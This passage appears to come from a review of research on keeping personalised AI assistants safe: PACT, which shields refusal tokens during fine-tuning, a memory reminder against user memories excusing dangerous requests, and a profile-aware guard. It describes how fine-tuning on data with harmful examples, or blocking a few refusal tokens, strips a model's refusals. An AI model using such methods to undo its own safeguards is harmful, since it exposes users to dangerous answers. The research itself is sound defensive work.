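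Safety is a weighted penalty here, not a fixed limit, so training can accept an unsafe film if it gains enough on other objectives. That may be acceptable for an unpleasant scene in a film, but for a drug that could kill the user, a developer would want the kind of veto that Hao and colleagues use for specific triggers.

### Protecting refusals during tuning

Tuning a model to people's preferences can remove its refusals even when none of those preferences are harmful. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard called PACT, based on the idea that refusals depend on a few words.

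To find those words, they compared the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its base version, which has had no safety training. They measured how much more probable the chat version made each token in replies to harmful requests. The 50 tokens with the largest increases included "I", "cannot", "Such" and "provide". The base model normally gave harmful answers to 33.5% of harmful requests. This fell to 0.5% when the researchers made the 50 tokens more likely, and rose to 41.5% when they blocked those tokens. Doing the same to random tokens hardly changed the rate.

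During tuning, PACT adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = L_task + λ · KL(reference ‖ tuned model, on the safety tokens)

The reference is the original safe model, and the extra term grows as the tuned model's probabilities for these tokens move away from the reference's. Suppose only "cannot" and "can" matter at some point in a reply, and the reference gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If tuning has changed these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and with λ = 3 it adds 1.1 to the loss. The term doesn't apply to other words, so tuning can still change them.

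Harmful training examples can also distort the reference model's output, because it processes the same text. PACT therefore has the reference model process each reply a second time without the user's request, and combines the two results. In the news classification tests, this second pass reduced harmful answers more than the choice of tokens did. Restricting the extra term to safety tokens lowered the harmful-answer rate from 73% to 69%, giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the second pass lowered it to 10.5%.

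The table shows how often the Qwen chat model gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The rate was 7% before any tuning.

| Tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary tuning | Harmful answers, PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary tuning | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 10% harmful examples | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Sentiment, 10% harmful examples | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
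| News topics, 10% harmful examples | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| News topics, no harmful examples | 8.0% | 6.0% | 90.9% | 88.6% |

PACT prevented most of the damage from harmful examples, though the rate on maths was still four times what it had been before tuning. The last row is closest to a user with harmless tastes. There, ordinary tuning raised the rate by only one point, so PACT had little damage to prevent, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Harmless data has done far more damage to other models, such as Mistral, so testing PACT on one of those models would be more informative.

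Personal preferences may also be harder to combine with PACT than these tasks. A label for a news story is a word or two long, whereas a style preference affects every sentence. The safety tokens include common words such as "I", "can" and "but", so constraining them could interfere with learning how a user likes to be addressed. PACT also can't add safety that the reference model lacks. If the reference model would recommend fasting to a user with an ulcer, the tuned model would too. PACT preserves refusals, so it would do little about flattery.

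### Checking memories and answers

Protecting the weights doesn't help when the risk comes from the prompt. Guo and colleagues tested a remedy for intent legitimation. Before answering, the assistant identifies retrieved memories that might serve as an excuse, then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a dangerous request. The assistant keeps all the memories because they may still be useful for the answer.

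The remedy was tested on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. Usefulness was measured by how well the assistant answered questions about the user's past, using the F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Memory system | Harmful answers without the reminder | Harmful answers with it | F1 without the reminder | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
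| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

With MemOS and MemU, the reminder cut the harmful-answer rate by about a third and hardly changed usefulness. With A-Mem, the rate fell less, and F1, a measure of usefulness, dropped by 18.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the systems' different memory formats may explain this. The 18.6% figure is uncertain because A-Mem's F1 score with the reminder is identical to its BLEU-1 score without it, which may be a copying error. But BLEU-1, another measure of usefulness, fell by 37%, so the reminder probably did harm recall.

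Guo and colleagues take the results as evidence that intent legitimation causes much of the loss of safety. But GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 23.1% of the requests when it had no memories, and with MemOS and MemU the reminder lowered the rate below that. It must therefore have made the model more cautious in general, as well as reducing intent legitimation. Giving the reminder to a model without memories would separate the two effects. The reminder is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested on an assistant with personal memories, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and fairly weak model.

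Reminding an assistant not to let its memories of a user excuse a request does not make it use those memories to protect the user. Wu and colleagues designed a guard to do this, which runs alongside the assistant and needs no training. One language model extracts the user's lasting traits and current mood from the chat history, with a confidence score for each. Another rates the risk of the request for that user and chooses whether to allow it, allow it with precautions, refuse but offer an alternative, or refuse outright. The guard also checks the assistant's plan, its use of tools, what it saves to memory and its final reply.

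Having four possible responses improves on U-SafeBench's choice between answering and refusing. Wu and colleagues define the risk of an action as a weighted sum over kinds of harm, which can hide a serious danger. If health counts for a fifth of the total, a health risk of 0.9 with no other risks gives a total of only 0.18. Taking the largest risk, as Hao and colleagues do for specific triggers, would avoid this. Wu and colleagues also require every plan to satisfy a separate list of safety criteria, so the sum isn't the only safeguard.

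They report that the personal guard performs much better than guards that apply one policy to everyone. They wrote 132 test cases by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them to about 2,900, choosing cases where a small change to the profile would change the right decision. A guard that can't see the profile is bound to do badly on such cases, so the result doesn't show how often the personal guard would help in ordinary use.

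These guards also need to read and store a lot of personal information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that the same profiles could be used for surveillance, and suggest keeping them on the user's own device, letting them expire or leaving them under the user's control. Each option weakens the protection somewhat. When a profile expires, the guard may lose lasting information, such as a lifelong allergy, along with outdated details. A user who deletes their profile gets the same answers as everyone else again.
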